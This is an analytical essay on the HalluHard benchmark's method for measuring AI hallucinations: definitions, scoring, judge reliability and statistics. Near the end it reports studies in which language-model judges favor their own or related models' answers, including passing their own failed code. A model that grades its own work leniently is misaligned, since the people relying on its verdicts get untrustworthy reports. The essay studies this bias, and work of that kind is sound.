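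Two of the three types involve packages, probably because the seed questions follow the design of *Importing Phantoms*, Krishna and colleagues' study of made-up packages. But Fan and colleagues found more hallucinations in function calls than in imports and installation steps.

### Wrong but not invented

The judge prompt that Fan and colleagues print covers more than these three types. It also lists "incorrect install instructions" under installation and "incorrect claims about behavior" under function use, so an answer can fail without inventing anything. DESeq2, for example, is a real R package for analyzing genetic data, but an answer that says to install it with the usual command, `install.packages`, gives an incorrect instruction. By default, that command does not find DESeq2 because the package belongs to a separate collection called Bioconductor.

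Other researchers define hallucinated code differently. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues, 2026) describes it as code that would work if the imagined functions or arguments existed. The paper compares syntax errors to grammatical mistakes and does not count them as hallucinations. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) treats the misuse of a real function as a borderline case. *CodeTD* (2026) uses a broader definition that includes any code that does not solve the user's problem. The table applies three of these standards to some hypothetical cases.

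| Fault in the answer | The three types | The printed prompt | *CodeTD* |
|---|---|---|---|
| It calls `df.remove_nulls()` | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It gives the usual install command for DESeq2 | No | Yes | If the code fails as a result |
| It says that Python's `list.sort()` returns a new list, when it reorders the existing one | No | Yes | If the code relies on this |
| It sorts orders from oldest to newest, but the user wanted the reverse | No | Probably not | Yes |

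The last row shows the most common kind of fault. According to *CodeTD*, about 78% of incorrect code contains a logical error, meaning that the code runs but does the wrong thing. A model can therefore have a low hallucination rate on HalluHard's coding tasks and still write many programs that don't do what the user wanted.

There is a good case for counting false claims about code behavior as hallucinations. In the citation-based sets, a claim fails if it misdescribes a real source, and a false description of `list.sort()` is the same kind of failure. Wrong install commands seem more like ordinary errors, such as a wrong year in a citation.

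Outdated code is harder to classify. The developers of pandas removed the function `DataFrame.append` in 2023, but older code on the web still uses it. A model that uses it is repeating its training data accurately, and Fan and colleagues exclude stale training data from their definition of hallucination. However, their prompt does not include this exception, so a judge that reads the current documentation could report that the function does not exist.

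The choice of definition can change the numbers a lot. In *Hallucination Inspector*, Tileria, Pârțachi and colleagues (2026) had two open-weight models update 51 pieces of Android code that used outdated functions. One of the models, Codestral, got 36 wrong, but only 21 of its answers contained something invented. The other wrong answers had different mistakes, such as a real constant that was wrong for the task. We can't separate these two kinds of error in HalluHard's results. Function use is the largest category, and the prompt widens it, but Fan and colleagues do not report how many of its cases involved a function or argument that does not exist.

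### One fault fails the whole answer

A single fault of any type makes the whole answer a hallucination, so an answer with one wrong argument in 200 lines gets the same result as an answer built entirely on made-up packages. Once the judge finds one fault of a given type, it moves on to the next type. If the first of five imports is made up, it does not check the other four. Stopping early saves time and cannot change the verdict, but the results don't show how many faults an answer contains.

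Long answers are more likely to fail under this rule, for the same reason that claims containing many facts are. If each call is right 98% of the time, independently of the others, an answer with five calls fails 10% of the time, one with 20 calls 33%, and one with 40 calls 55%. The real increase is probably smaller, because faults tend to cluster. If every answer had 20 calls, Claude Opus 4.5's coding failure rate of 25.7% would mean that 98.5% of its calls were right, and GPT-5-nano's rate of 71.0% would mean 94%. These figures are illustrations, because Fan and colleagues do not report how many calls the answers contain.

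Tests that check only package names give much lower hallucination rates than HalluHard. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) reports package hallucination rates of 4.62% to 6.10% for five models tested on 199,845 prompts in April 2026. One of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, has a hallucination rate of 62.5% on HalluHard's coding questions. The questions differ, but much of the gap probably arises because HalluHard also checks functions and judges each answer as a whole.

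Whole-answer grading makes sense for someone who wants to run the program, since one invented function can stop it from working. It is less useful for judging how much repair the program needs, which may be a single line.

Code grading also treats refusals differently from the citation-based sets, where an answer without claims drops out of the calculation. In coding, the denominator is all answers, so a refusal counts as an answer without hallucinations and lowers the hallucination rate. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* reports refusal rates from 1.27% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 31.51% for GPT-5.4-mini. Fan and colleagues do not report refusal rates for HalluHard's coding set.

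### Results by language and search setting

Each coding answer needs only one check instead of several, so Fan and colleagues were able to use all 200 coding seeds. With three turns each, that gives 600 answers per model, or about 150 per programming language. The table shows the percentage of answers with a hallucination for some of the models, all released between August and December 2025.

| Model | All | Elixir | Python | R | Scala |
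|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 15.8 | 18.0 | 11.3 | 18.0 | 16.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 25.7 | 23.3 | 20.0 | 30.0 | 29.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 29.0 | 32.0 | 22.0 | 30.0 | 32.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.7 | 42.0 | 21.3 | 21.3 | 42.0 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 32.2 | 35.0 | 30.0 | 29.3 | 34.0 |
| GPT-5-nano | 71.0 | 84.7 | 56.7 | 62.7 | 80.0 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 74.6 | 85.3 | 59.7 | 72.0 | 81.3 |

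Web search cut the number of GPT-5.2-thinking answers with hallucinations from about 193 to 95, with improvements in all four languages. Claude Opus 4.5 did slightly worse with search, hallucinating in about 20 more answers out of 600, 13 of them in Elixir. A difference of that size could easily be chance. Fan and colleagues do not discuss why search didn't help Claude with code at all, when it greatly reduced Claude's hallucination rate in the research set. Claude may have seldom used its search tool for programming questions, but they do not report how often either model searched.

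Of the 17 configurations in the full results, 15 had their lowest hallucination rate in Python. Gemini 3 Pro did equally well in Python and R, and GPT-5.2-thinking did better in R by about one answer. Fan and colleagues suggest this is further evidence that models hallucinate more about niche subjects, since far more Python code is available to learn from. That is plausible, but the judge is also a language model and was probably trained on more Python too. It may wrongly flag more Elixir and Scala code, because it has had less training in those languages and may find less documentation for them.

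Reasoning lowered GPT-5's rate in the other three languages but raised it in Python, from 28.7% to 34.7%. GPT-5.2 shows the same pattern, with its Python rate rising from 22.7% to 30.0%. Fan and colleagues note that models with stronger reasoning tend to write longer, more detailed answers, which leave more room for mistakes. If that also holds for code, whole-answer grading would magnify the effect. Reasoning may add more calls than it corrects when a model already knows the library well.

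### Can GPT-5-mini judge code?

Fan and colleagues compared their judge with human annotators on research and legal answers, but they report no human check of the coding verdicts. The coding judge works differently, so those results do not apply to it.

The most direct evidence from other work is discouraging. Tileria and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini to find invented names in updated Android code from two models, Codestral and Qwen2.5. Half of the Codestral answers it flagged used only real names, and it missed 44% of those that contained a hallucination. For Qwen2.5, both figures were a third. The test was small, and its standard was strict because GPT-5-mini also had to give the right explanation. Tileria and colleagues do not mention web search, which should help HalluHard's judge considerably.

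Erfanian and colleagues tested eight judge models on 1,951 pairs of code completions, each with one correct completion and one containing a hallucination. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.5, judged both completions correctly in 92.1% of pairs. GPT-5.4-mini, a later model than HalluHard's judge, did so in 74.8% and wrongly rejected 10.6% of the correct completions. Invented imports were harder to detect than invented functions for every judge but one. A web search should help most with invented imports, because a real package normally has its own web page.

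Other studies have found that model judges reject good code. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that they often do so even with a simple prompt, and that elaborate prompts make the problem worse. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), some judges complained about code they couldn't see, though it was part of Java's standard library. HalluHard's judge could make a similar mistake with recent functions. GPT-5-mini's training data ends in May 2024 and GPT-5.2's in August 2025, so GPT-5.2 may use a function that the judge can learn about only by searching.

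The risk of a false alarm grows with the number of calls in an answer. If the judge had an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each correct call, 18% of faultless answers with 20 calls would fail. In HalluHard's results, however, the judge flagged only 15.8% of the answers from GPT-5.2-thinking with search. If it flags faulty answers at least as often as faultless ones, it flagged at most 15.8% of this model's faultless answers.

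If the same limit holds for other models, at least 66% of GPT-5-nano's answers contained a fault, close to the published 71.0%. For Claude Opus 4.5 without search, the minimum is 12%, compared with a published 25.7%. False alarms could therefore substantially inflate the low coding rates but would have fairly little effect on the high ones. Fan and colleagues do not make this calculation. The limit may not hold for other models, because answers written with web search may be easier to confirm.

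### Running the code instead

Unlike legal arguments, programs can be tested by running them. Simon Willison, a software developer, pointed out in 2025 that an invented function produces an error as soon as someone runs the code, and the programmer or the model can then fix it. Willison thinks the real risk comes from mistakes that don't cause an immediate error.

An invented package can still install without an error if an attacker has published malicious software under a name that models tend to make up. A test that only ran the code could then pass the answer. The five models in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* all invented the same 127 package names, and 53 of those were still available to register when the study came out.

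Erfanian and colleagues labeled their examples by running each program in a container, an isolated environment with the software it needs. The correct version had to run, and the hallucinated version had to produce the expected error, such as Python's `AttributeError` for an invented function. These labels are much more reliable than a model's judgment, but only about 5% of the files they had collected could run on their own. Even among those, about 40% of the examples worked at the first attempt, and about 75% worked after Claude Sonnet helped repair the environments.

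HalluHard's answers are probably more self-contained than files from large projects, but a program that synchronizes a cluster still needs several computers to run, and other programs need a database or a password. *CodeTD* adds that tests can be incomplete, and that running them can be expensive or unsafe.

Running the code would also miss some of what HalluHard's judge looks for. An invented function causes no error if the test never reaches the line that calls it. Some Python functions accept arguments of any name, so an invented argument can pass unnoticed. A false explanation in the text around the code doesn't affect the program. But a missing data file would cause an error even if the model had invented nothing.

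A static check inspects code without running it, so it doesn't require setting up an environment. Miranda-Pena and colleagues found that such tools detected between 14% and 85% of library hallucinations in Python, depending on the model and the set of questions. Tileria and colleagues built a tool that compares every name in the code with the official Android documentation. It raised no false alarms and found 73% of the hallucinations from one model and 90% from the other, far better than GPT-5-mini. It sometimes missed invented calls that used a real function's name with different arguments.

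HalluHard would need a similar list of names for every library an answer might use, in four languages. Package names are easier to check, because each language has public registries that a program can search. Fan and colleagues could use these registries to check imports and installation steps, and use the language model only for function calls and claims about behavior.

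## How verdicts become a hallucination rate

For each model, the judge gives up to 5,100 verdicts. Up to 4,500 are on claims (1,500 each from the legal, research and medical sets), and 600 are on whole coding answers. Fan and colleagues turn the verdicts into one percentage per set and then average the four.

In the citation-based sets, the hallucination rate is

H = hallucinated claims / extracted and verifiable claims × 100

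If a model had 1,500 verifiable claims and the judge rejected 444 of them, its rate would be 29.6%, the score of Claude Opus 4.5 with search in the research set. In the coding set, the rate is

H = hallucinated responses / all responses × 100

Claude Opus 4.5's coding rate without search, 25.7%, corresponds to 154 of 600 responses.

"All responses" is not quite literal, because one of DeepSeek-Reasoner's coding answers seems to be missing from the count. The model's published rate for Python is 59.7%, which is impossible with 150 answers, since 89 hallucinated answers would give 59.3% and 90 would give 60.0%. The rate fits 89 out of 149, and the model's overall coding rate of 74.6% fits 447 out of 599. Perhaps the model or the judge returned nothing usable for the missing answer.

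### Abstentions and sources that do not open

An abstention does not count as a hallucination, and neither does a claim whose source the judge cannot open. It is less clear whether claims with inaccessible sources stay in the denominator. The formula covers only "verifiable" claims, which suggests that they are excluded. But the judge is instructed to mark them "No" for hallucination, as it does for claims that pass both tests, so a script that counted only the yes and no answers would include them.

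Suppose a model makes 100 claims. The judge rejects 27, accepts 63 and cannot open the sources of the other 10.

| Treatment of the 10 inaccessible claims | Calculation | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| They leave the denominator | 27 / 90 | 30% |
| They stay in as non-hallucinations | 27 / 100 | 27% |

If a share *u* of the claims is inaccessible, keeping them in the denominator multiplies the hallucination rate by 1 − *u*. With *u* at 10%, a rate of 80% would fall to 72%. For the same *u*, the drop in percentage points is largest for the models with the highest rates.

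The paper does not make clear which rule the researchers applied. Its description of the judge mentions an error flag for technical failures, separate from the verdict, that would make these claims easy to remove, but the printed output format has no field for the flag. The formula and the flag make it somewhat more likely that the researchers removed them.

The published rates limit how large this problem can be for some models. GPT-5-nano's hallucination rate in the research set was 96.9%, so if inaccessible claims stayed in the denominator, they made up at most 3.1% of its claims. This limit does not apply to models with search, which may have more inaccessible claims because they cite more real web pages, and only real pages can block a visitor.

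The instructions also count both 403 and 404 web errors as technical problems. A 403 error means that the site refused access, which is not evidence against the citation. A 404 error means that the site has no page at that address. The page may have moved, but an invented link usually produces the same error. A judge that follows the instructions literally could therefore excuse an invented link. It would often still catch it, because it also searches for the source by name and must reject a source it cannot find.

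The few abstentions that get past the extractor raise the same question as the inaccessible sources, but they should affect the denominator very little.

### One average from four sets

The headline score is the plain mean of the four rates. For Claude Opus 4.5 with search, it is

(33.0 + 29.6 + 29.2 + 29.0) / 4 = 30.2%

The table shows how some of the averages arise. Its last column leaves out coding, a calculation that Fan and colleagues do not make.

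| Model | Legal | Research | Medical | Coding | Published average | Average without coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 | 30.6 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 | 45.7 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 | 60.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 | 71.5 |
| GPT-5 | 52.8 | 91.1 | 92.8 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 78.9 |
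| DeepSeek-Chat | 56.4 | 90.1 | 89.0 | 67.8 | 75.8 | 78.5 |

Claude's four rates with search are similar enough that their mean describes each fairly well. GPT-5.2-thinking's rates vary more. Its average of 38.2% is well above its coding rate and well below its research and medical rates, so it is a poor guide to any of the three. Fan and colleagues at one point give "~30%" for both models with search, as does HalluHard's website, but their table lists 38.2% for GPT-5.2-thinking.

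The mean can also mislead because it combines rates per claim with rates per answer. Claude hallucinated in 29.6% of research claims and 29.0% of coding answers, but the share of answers with a hallucination was almost certainly higher in research. A research answer usually contributes five claims, and if each had an independent 29.6% chance of failing, 83% of the answers would contain at least one hallucination. The true share is probably lower, because failures tend to cluster in the same answers, but it would be as low as about 30% only if every failure were in an answer whose claims all failed.

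The 30.2% is therefore not a share of any single total. The Decoder reported it as "incorrect information in nearly a third of all cases", without specifying what a case is. The Decoder also described unsupported claims as incorrect, though some of them may be true.

Pooling all the verdicts instead would cut coding's share of the score from 25% to about 12% (600 of 5,100 verdicts). Assuming that every set had its full 1,500 claims, Claude's score with search would hardly change, at 30.4%, but GPT-5.2-thinking's would rise to about 42%. Pooling isn't obviously better, because it would still mix the units, and equal weights are at least easy for a reader to see.

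The four sets have equal weight, but coding and law affect the ranking more because most models do badly in research and medicine. Among the models without search, legal rates span 44 points and coding rates 49. Research rates span only about 22 points, from 75.3% to 96.9%, and medical rates have a similar range. GPT-5 beats DeepSeek-Chat by four points on the published average, but its lead comes entirely from coding and law, and the two are practically level without coding.

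### How the three turns enter

The judge grades each answer separately, and Fan and colleagues average the hallucination rates over the three turns. If a model's rates were 25%, 30% and 35%, its score would be 30%. Pooling the claims would give the same score if every answer supplied five claims, and very nearly the same score otherwise.

Hallucination rates rise over the turns in the citation-based sets, so the published rates there are higher than the rate a user would face after asking only one question. In coding, where the rate falls, the published figure is lower than the rate for first answers.

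A wrong source can count more than once. If a model invents a paper in its first answer and cites it again in the second and third, the judge may record three hallucinations, provided that the random draw of five claims picks it up each time. Fan and colleagues counted how many incorrect references from the first turn came back later in the research conversations:

| Model | Incorrect references in the first turn | Repeated later | Share repeated |
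|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 166 | 34 | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 152 | 19 | 12.5% |
| GPT-5-thinking | 223 | 21 | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 331 | 21 | 6.3% |
| GPT-5 | 299 | 16 | 5.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 256 | 10 | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 433 | 16 | 3.7% |

The percentages make the models look more different than they are. DeepSeek-Reasoner and GPT-5 each repeated 16 wrong references, but DeepSeek-Reasoner has the lower percentage because it made more mistakes to begin with. GPT-5.2 is the only model that stands out in both percentage and count.

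### Do early mistakes cause later ones?

Fan and colleagues argue that they do, and compare the pattern to the "self-conditioning effect" that Sinha and colleagues described in 2025, in which a model's own errors in its context make further errors more likely.

Simple repetition can account for only part of the rise. The second and third turns together supply up to 1,000 claims. If each of GPT-5.2's 34 repeated references led to one failed claim, they would add 3.4 percentage points to its rate in those turns, or 6.8 points if each appeared in both turns. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figures are 1 and 2 points. A reference that supports several claims could add more, but for most models the effect looks small.

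Self-conditioning could also occur without repetition. A model that has already cited a made-up paper might become more likely to make up another, or it might build a new argument on a false result from its first answer. Counts of repeated references would miss both effects.

The published numbers give some reason to think that reference errors did not become more common in later turns. The first turn has at most 500 sampled claims, so Claude Opus 4.5's 256 incorrect references would mean a reference failure rate of at least 51% in that turn. Its rate over all three turns was 38.6%, which would leave about 32% for the later two. For GPT-5.2-thinking, the same calculation gives 30% in the first turn and 27% afterwards. If this is right, the hallucination rate rose over the turns because the models described sources less accurately, while the references became slightly better. That would fit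 a conversation that moves towards finer detail at least as well as it fits one bad reference leading to another.

This calculation assumes that the counts cover only the sampled claims, which Fan and colleagues do not say. If they do, DeepSeek-Reasoner's 433 incorrect references would be at least 87% of its first-turn claims, compared with 66% for DeepSeek-Chat, a surprisingly large gap between two versions of the same model. The counts may therefore come from a larger set of claims, in which case this calculation would no longer support the hint.

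An experiment could test whether early mistakes cause later ones or follow-up questions are simply harder. The researchers could correct the errors in a first answer, then ask the model the same second question once after the original answer and once after the corrected one. If early mistakes cause later ones, the model should hallucinate less after the corrected answer. The researchers could also rewrite second and third questions to make sense on their own and ask them in new conversations. High hallucination rates in those conversations would show that the follow-up questions are harder.

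The hallucination rate clearly rises over the turns in these conversations, but without such a test we can't tell why. We can't tell from the coding results either. The rate falls in coding, even though the model's earlier code, including its mistakes, is also in its context. Either self-conditioning is weak in code or the narrowing of the task outweighs it.

### Sampling error

Each score comes from a sample of questions and claims, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different result. For *n* independent claims and a true rate *p*, the usual 95% margin of error is

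1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 1,500 claims and a rate of 30%, this gives 2.3 percentage points either way. But the claims are not independent. They come from 100 conversations with up to 15 claims each, and claims from the same conversation share a topic, a difficulty and sometimes a source. If *m* is the number of claims per conversation and ρ the correlation between verdicts within one, the margin becomes

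1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n × [1 + (m − 1)ρ])

Fan and colleagues do not report ρ, so the table tries several values.

| Correlation within a conversation | Equivalent number of independent claims | Margin at a rate of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,500 | ±2.3 points |
| 0.1 | 625 | ±3.6 points |
| 0.3 | 288 | ±5.3 points |
| 1 | 100 | ±9.0 points |

The last row shows the extreme case in which all the claims in a conversation pass or fail together. A correlation between 0.1 and 0.3 seems plausible, but that is a guess. Fan and colleagues say their number of claims is enough for a "reliable and statistically meaningful estimate" but give no margins of error.

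Fan and colleagues repeated the benchmark at different temperatures, which gives some idea of the noise. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of each word. Where the setting was available, they mostly used 0, the least random. GLM-4.7-thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had average hallucination rates of 77.1%, 77.2% and 77.5% at temperatures of 0, 0.6 and 1. Claude Opus 4.5 had rates of 60.0% at temperature 0 and 59.6% at 1. The researchers conclude that temperature has a negligible effect.

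The rates for individual sets varied more. GLM's legal rate was 67.7%, 64.6% and 69.4% across three runs, a range of 4.8 points. If claims were independent, two runs of the same model should rarely differ by more than about 3.4 points. Some of the larger gap is expected because it compares the two most distant of three runs, and temperature may have had a small effect after all. Clustered claims would also produce a larger gap.

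The averages are steadier because errors in the four sets partly cancel. For Claude Opus 4.5 with search, the margin of error on the average is about 1.4 points if all verdicts are independent, 1.9 with a correlation of 0.1, and 2.6 with 0.3. Its 8-point lead over GPT-5.2-thinking with search is far too large to be chance. GPT-5.2 without reasoning, at 58.8%, and Claude Opus 4.5 without search, at 60.0%, are too close to rank. So are DeepSeek-Chat and DeepSeek-Reasoner, which are one point apart. Fan and colleagues also treat those two as equal.

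Comparisons within a single set need more care. GPT-5.2-thinking's legal rate was 2.1 points higher with search than without it, which is no evidence that search made it worse. The legal results for different amounts of reasoning are harder to interpret. GPT-5.2's rate was 28.8% with low reasoning, 33.5% with medium and 25.7% with high. The difference between low and medium could be chance if the claims cluster, but the 7.8-point difference between medium and high is probably too large to be chance, and there is no obvious reason why medium reasoning should be the worst.

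This matters for the ranking because Fan and colleagues tested every model at its default setting, which is medium for GPT-5.2-thinking. If its legal rate came from the high setting and the other three rates stayed the same, its average would be 51.8% instead of 53.8%.

These margins reflect only which questions and claims were sampled. A larger sample would shrink them but would not reduce the mistakes that the judge makes consistently.

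### Newer models

In June and July 2026, the researchers posted hallucination rates for models newer than those in the paper, including 46.8% for GPT-5.4-thinking and 74.8% for GLM-5.2. If both models ran without search, the natural comparisons are GPT-5.2-thinking (53.8%) and GLM-4.7-thinking (77.1%). GPT's 7-point improvement is clearly more than noise, but GLM's 2.3-point improvement might not be.

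Comparisons of hallucination rates across months are also less certain because the judge relies on the live web, which changes over time. Rerunning an older model alongside each new one would show how much of a difference in rates comes from changes in the web.

### Should scores without search count?

In response to the updated results, AI researcher Florian Brand argued publicly that only the scores with search matter. Maksym Andriushchenko, one of HalluHard's authors, replied that models cannot search for every statement they make.

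The choice of score also changes which model ranks higher. Without search, GPT-5.2-thinking beats Claude Opus 4.5 by about 6 points, but with search, Claude wins by 8.

Brand's position makes sense for anyone who wants an answer with sources, because a model that can look up a citation has no good reason to recall it from memory. In research and medicine, search cut Claude's hallucination rates from about 85% to under 30%, so a score without search is a poor guide to what a user of Claude with search would get.

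Andriushchenko's point also accurately describes how models work. A long answer contains dozens of statements, and each search takes time and money, so a model looks up only some of them. The rest still comes from memory. Scores without search measure how reliable that memory is, and they show whether a new model has itself improved or just has a better search tool.

The models decided when to search, so the scores with search already include statements they didn't look up. If Claude answered part of a legal question from memory and got a citation wrong, that error counts toward its 33.0% hallucination rate. The scores with search are therefore the better guide to what users of a search-enabled model will see, even if Andriushchenko is right that no model searches for everything.

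The paper reports scores with search for only two of its 17 configurations. Someone choosing between Gemini and DeepSeek therefore has only their results from memory. These are an unreliable guide to how models rank with search, as the reversal between GPT and Claude shows. Fan and colleagues also do not report whether the model had looked up the claims that failed, which would be useful to know.

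## How well the judge agrees with people

Fan and colleagues had people check the judge's verdicts in two of the four sets, research and law. For the research set, two postgraduate students independently listed more than 120 claims in ten answers and decided whether each claim's reference and content were right. This was slow because they had to understand the cited papers before judging the content.

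When the students agreed on a verdict, the researchers treated it as correct and compared it with the verdicts of three automatic judges: the researchers' own, the one based on an OpenAI model with web search, and SAFE.

| Comparison | Agreement on reference | Agreement on content |
|---|---|---|
| The two students with each other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's judge with the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |
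| OpenAI's web-search judge with the students | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE with the students | 94.0% | 81.8% |

The content column matters more for the hallucination rate, because a failed reference automatically counts as a content failure too.

Fan and colleagues conclude from the 88% agreement on content that their judge is reliable. But the first row of the table is not quite comparable with the others, because the judges' scores seem to leave out the claims on which the students disagreed, which were probably the hardest. The percentages are consistent with a set of 107 claims, with the students agreeing on the reference for 100 and on the content for 99. The paper does not give these counts, and 107 is fewer than the 120 claims that both students extracted.

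If the counts are right, we can add back the claims on which the two students disagreed. The judge must agree with exactly one student on each of these, so its average agreement with the two is 50%. Over all 107 claims, HalluHard's judge would then agree with an individual student on about 94% of references and 85% of contents. That makes it about as good as a second student at checking references, but 7 or 8 percentage points worse at checking content.

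### How much 120 claims can show

With about 120 claims, an agreement rate of 87.9% has a 95% margin of error of roughly 6 points. The claims come from only ten answers, and if verdicts within an answer had a correlation of 0.1, the margin would grow to 8 or 9 points.

The judge's lead over its rivals is correspondingly uncertain. Of the 99 claims, it got three more right than OpenAI's judge and six more than SAFE. All the judges graded the same claims, so comparing two of them depends on the claims that only one of the two got right. Fan and colleagues describe one claim that only OpenAI's judge got right, so there must be at least four that HalluHard's judge got right and OpenAI's got wrong. If two judges were equally good, five such claims would split four to one or more unevenly over a third of the time.

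The evidence against SAFE is a little stronger. A six-to-zero split would occur by chance about 3% of the time, and a seven-to-one split about 7%. HalluHard's judge is therefore probably better than SAFE. This test doesn't show that it is more accurate than OpenAI's judge, and its clearer advantage is that it costs less.

Fan and colleagues report no human check for medicine or coding. The results from research and law may carry over to medicine, where the judge works the same way, but not to coding.

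### The legal check

For the legal set, the researchers drew 100 of the judge's verdicts at random and asked one annotator with internet access whether they agreed. The annotator agreed with 94% of the reference verdicts and 86% of the content verdicts. The margin of error on the content figure is about 7 percentage points.

The students worked from scratch, but the legal annotator reviewed verdicts the judge had already made, which probably raised the agreement. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, studied a very similar task, in which annotators decided whether a cited passage gave a sentence full, partial or no support. Annotators working from scratch chose the same label as GPT-4o for 56% of 6,742 sentence-passage pairs. When they could see GPT-4o's label, they chose it for 72% of 4,165 pairs. The two sets covered different topics,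 so seeing the label may not account for the whole difference. But if the effect in HalluHard were even half as large, an annotator working from scratch would have agreed with only about 78% of the legal content verdicts.

HalluHard's yes-or-no verdicts also make agreement easier to reach. For 15% of the pairs in the from-scratch group, GPT-4o chose partial support and the annotator chose none. HalluHard would count both labels as failures, so agreement in that group would rise from 56% to at least 71%.

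Human labels can also be wrong. Thakur and colleagues gave 537 disputed pairs to another person, who had no part in the original labelling. In the from-scratch group, this person agreed with GPT-4o on 51% of pairs and with the original annotator on 31%. Some annotators had overlooked a supporting statement in the middle or at the end of a passage. Others had accepted a sentence that the passage did not support, perhaps because they already believed it. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that includes deliberately noisy labels, and reports that such noise hinders hallucination detectors.

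HalluHard's research check used two students, which protects it against careless mistakes. If each student made random mistakes on about 4% of the claims, they would disagree as often as they did, but they would make the same mistake on fewer than one claim in 500. Random mistakes therefore can't explain why the judge disagrees with the students' shared verdict on 12% of contents, although a misunderstanding that both students had could explain some of it. The legal check relies on one person, so it lacks this protection.

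### Where "supported" begins

Some disagreements come from the rules rather than from a mistake about the source. For example, the judge rejected the citation whose page range was off by one, while the students accepted it. A more accurate judge would still reject it under the exact-match rule, so removing this disagreement requires either changing the rule or having the students apply it as strictly.

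The annotator confirmed the volume and page numbers of *Chapa*, a real decision, but the judge could not. Better evidence would have settled this dispute, which was about how to treat incomplete evidence rather than what the source supports. The judge's instructions put the burden of proof on the citation.

In the other two cases, the answer added something to its source. One answer, in the research set, cited a 2006 book by Carol Dweck for the idea that teachers should treat struggle as part of learning and ask guiding questions instead of solving a problem for the student. The answer included sample questions for physics, such as "Can you draw a diagram?" HalluHard's judge found the general advice in the book but not the questions, and rejected the claim. OpenAI's judge treated the questions as illustrations and accepted the claim, as the students did.

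Fan and colleagues count this as a failure of their judge, but under their own instructions a paraphrase may not add detail. The right verdict depends on whether a reader would think the sample questions were Dweck's. That mistake wouldn't matter to a teacher looking for ideas, but a student who quoted the questions as Dweck's in an essay would be misattributing them.

The judge was too lenient on a claim about a trademark case involving Zatarain's, which sold a coating mix called "Fish-Fri". The court treated the name as descriptive despite its spelling. Descriptive names generally get less trademark protection than names that only hint at the product. The model turned the ruling into a broader rule about when puns and double meanings count as descriptive. The judge accepted this claim, but the annotator rejected it because the court's opinion applies no such general rule.

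In both cases, the model added something plausible that was not in the source. The judge rejected the classroom questions but accepted the legal rule, which is arguably the more serious addition because a lawyer might rely on it in court. The judge therefore isn't consistently too strict or too lenient. Stricter instructions might have led it to reject the *Zatarain's* claim, but would also produce more rejections like the one on Dweck.

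The students had the same difficulty. In most of their disagreements about content, one wanted the source to contain the claim's specific terms, while the other accepted the same idea in different words. Their disagreements about references mostly involved citations that gave only an author and a year. One student would pick a plausible work, and the other would decide it didn't fit the topic. These disagreements about references had little effect on the final verdict, because both students agreed that the content of such claims lacked support.

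### An OpenAI model grades OpenAI's models

GPT-5-mini judges every answer, and seven of the 17 ranked configurations are OpenAI models, including GPT-5-mini itself. Fan and colleagues report no test of whether the judge favors OpenAI models.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence, because its judges also gave yes-or-no verdicts on one criterion at a time. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, GPT-5 scored its own answers 4 to 5 points out of 100 higher than a panel of five models did, after adjustment for its general strictness. On coding tests, where the researchers could check verdicts by running the code, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own failed answers as those of unrelated models. These mistakes were still rare, as 97% of its verdicts were correct overall.

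Most of the OpenAI models in HalluHard are from the judge's family but are not the judge itself, and the evidence on whether judges favor such models is mixed. On HealthBench, GPT-5 did not favor gpt-oss-120B, another OpenAI model. But *Play Favorites* (2025) reports that GPT and Claude judges tended to give higher scores to other models from their own family. In *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, the judges GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were somewhat less likely to call an answer unacceptable if it came from a model in their own family.

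In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four open-weight model families choose between two answers, both written by other models. Judges supported their own family's answers 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more than judges from other families supported the same answers. Text from a judge's own family was also easier for it to predict, and controlling for this reduced the measured effect by 61%.

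*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest bias toward GPT. Eight models answered 620 questions from practicing doctors and then ranked all the answers without seeing which model had written them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.2 positions higher than the other judges did. The gap was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol (2.9) and GPT-5.6 Terra (2.2). However, when the models scored answers from 0 to 5, Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did. HalluHard's judge doesn't compare answers with each other, so the ranking results may exaggerate the risk.

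In the citation-based sets, the judge sees one short claim and evidence from the web, so it has little of a model's style to recognise. Bias is a greater concern in coding, where the judge reads the whole answer and nobody has checked its verdicts.

Even a modest bias could change some of the rankings. If the judge understated the hallucination rates of OpenAI's models by 4 points, correcting for that would shrink GPT-5.2-thinking's lead over Claude Opus 4.5 without search from about 6 points to 2, and GPT-5.2 without reasoning would fall behind Claude. Claude's 8-point lead with search is safer, since such a bias would have made it look smaller than it is.

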